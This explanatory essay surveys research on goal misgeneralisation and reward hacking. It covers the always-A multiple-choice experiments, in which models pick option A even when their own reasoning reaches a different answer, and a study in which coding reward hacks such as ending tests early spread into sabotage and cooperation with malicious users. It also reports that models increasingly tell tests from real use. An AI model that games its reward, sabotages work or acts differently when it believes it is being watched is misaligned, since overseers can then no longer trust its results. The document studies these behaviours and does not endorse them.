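A red cross is worth 1 in every row, so all three agents do equally well on the last stage of training. But when they are offered a green cross and a green diamond, the first agent prefers the cross, the second has no preference, and the third prefers the diamond, although the last stage of its training rewarded only crosses.

The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, it predicted the preferred object in 79 to 88 per cent of clear cases, depending on how one counts episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It also made useful predictions about two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage ones. A version that ignored the first stage did clearly worse, but one that ignored only the order of the stages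 did almost as well as the full model, so order has a real but usually small effect.

These agents may not have been at the exact maximum of their reward. At the fitted settings, an agent at the model's optimum reaches a lone goal object only about 81 per cent of the time. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. They are interested in the question because language models also go through several stages of training, but they have not tested whether the same rules apply to language models.

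### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of CoinRun. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained open models on 1,266 of them with GRPO. In the biased version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A. In the control version, the correct answer moved around. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions:

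| Model | Training | Accuracy | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | control | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | control | 82% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | always A | 31% | 94% |

A model that chooses A 99 per cent of the time would get about 99 per cent of the biased training questions right, but its accuracy on the test is close to that of random guessing. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems on the test after the same biased training, so the confounded reward doesn't always produce the shortcut.

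Mishra and colleagues describe solving the problem and choosing A as strategies that earn identical reward, but this is true only for a model that never makes a mistake. A model that solves 67 per cent of the problems can raise its score to 100 per cent by always choosing A, so the shortcut earns more reward. The advantage was probably larger at the start, because in the first stage of training the model had to give a letter without any working. A model that solves nearly every problem has much less to gain. This may help explain why some larger models kept the intended behaviour, but it can't fully explain the results, since the Llama model collapsed even though it could score 82 per cent. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

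Some models that chose A could still do the maths. In one example, the model correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They measured how often the reasoning supported the right answer while the model chose a wrong one, using GPT-4.1-mini as a judge:

| Model | Control | Always A | After retraining |
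|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, based only on whether the final number in the working was correct, gave much lower rates, such as 19 per cent instead of 66 for Qwen2.5-3B after biased training. The exact rates are uncertain, but both methods showed a large increase in the same model.

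The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from a general-knowledge exam, the biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for roughly 72 to 80 per cent of questions, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for the controls. The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when it was option A, and in none when it was option B. A habit of choosing A explains this better than the model having become malicious, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Most of the larger Qwen and Llama models hardly ever chose the harmful option in either position.

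"After retraining" in the table refers to 200 further steps with the correct answers in random positions. This restored only some of the models. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the harmful option A 70 per cent of the time, and two of its three versions still chose A for about 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions. GRPO may make the bias towards A hard to remove, because the correctness reward produces no update when every attempt in a group chooses A, even if A is wrong.

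The correct answer was always at A, a much stronger coincidence than most training sets contain, and the tests outside maths were small. But the experiment shows that checking every training label for mistakes would not have found the problem, because the labels were all correct.

### The same cheat, with and without permission

It is often unclear whether a real language model's training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a shop. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. If so, the problem was the training objective rather than goal misgeneralisation.

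Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks for coding tasks, such as ending the test program early in a way that counts as a pass. They then trained it on some of Anthropic's coding environments in which such hacks worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

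The researchers then changed how the training prompt described the cheat. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Training rewarded the same behaviour with and without this permission, but the model generalised differently.

The update rule in the earlier section on reward makes this less surprising. An update makes an action more likely in a particular situation, which for a language model includes the prompt. One version of the training therefore strengthens whatever leads the model to cheat with permission, and the other whatever leads it to cheat without permission.

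The persona account suggests a more specific explanation. Suppose a model can act as a decent character or a malicious one, with initial probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. The malicious character cheats 90 per cent of the time in any case. The decent one cheats 90 per cent of the time with permission but only 1 per cent of the time without. If we treat training as evidence about which character is acting, a single cheat changes the probability of the malicious one as follows:

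| Training prompt | Before the cheat | After the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating is allowed | 5% | 5% |
| Cheating is not allowed | 5% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, and gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how the same rewarded act could strengthen different characters, depending on what the act means in context.

Giving the model permission to cheat doesn't fix the reward, so the model still learns to cheat and still programs poorly wherever cheating works. MacDiarmid and colleagues also taught the model about the cheats in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them in ordinary training. They found that ordinary safety training in a chat format made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Preventing the cheating also worked against the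 misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training.

### Whether models seek the score itself

A model that cheats may be aiming for a high score, or it may just have learned a trick that used to earn one. The best test is a situation where using the trick visibly lowers the score.

Shah and colleagues report such a case in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which changed from one episode to the next. In training, it often had an expert partner that visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. In the test, its new partner always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed this partner anyway, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It was not pursuing its score, since it kept following the partner even though its inputs included the reward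 it had just received, from which it could have detected that the plan was failing.

The language models that always chose A provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Their maths results don't rule out score-seeking, because a model that wanted a high score might also choose A if it believed the scoring still favoured A. But choosing killing as a career earned no reward, and the models stopped choosing it when it was moved to option B. This suggests a simple habit of choosing A, at least in the one small model that showed the behaviour strongly.

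We can learn little from either result about the most capable current models, which know far more about tests and scoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models exploiting loopholes in evaluations has become more common. A reward-seeker and a kludge would both do this. An experiment could distinguish them by offering a new loophole in a task where the model has good reason to believe its usual tricks will lower its score.

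Bengio and colleagues also report that models more often distinguish tests from real use. The CoinRun agent presumably did not recognise that researchers had moved the coin to test it. A language model might recognise a similar test and choose the answer it expects the researchers to want, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence about the model's goal than it would be for a maze agent.
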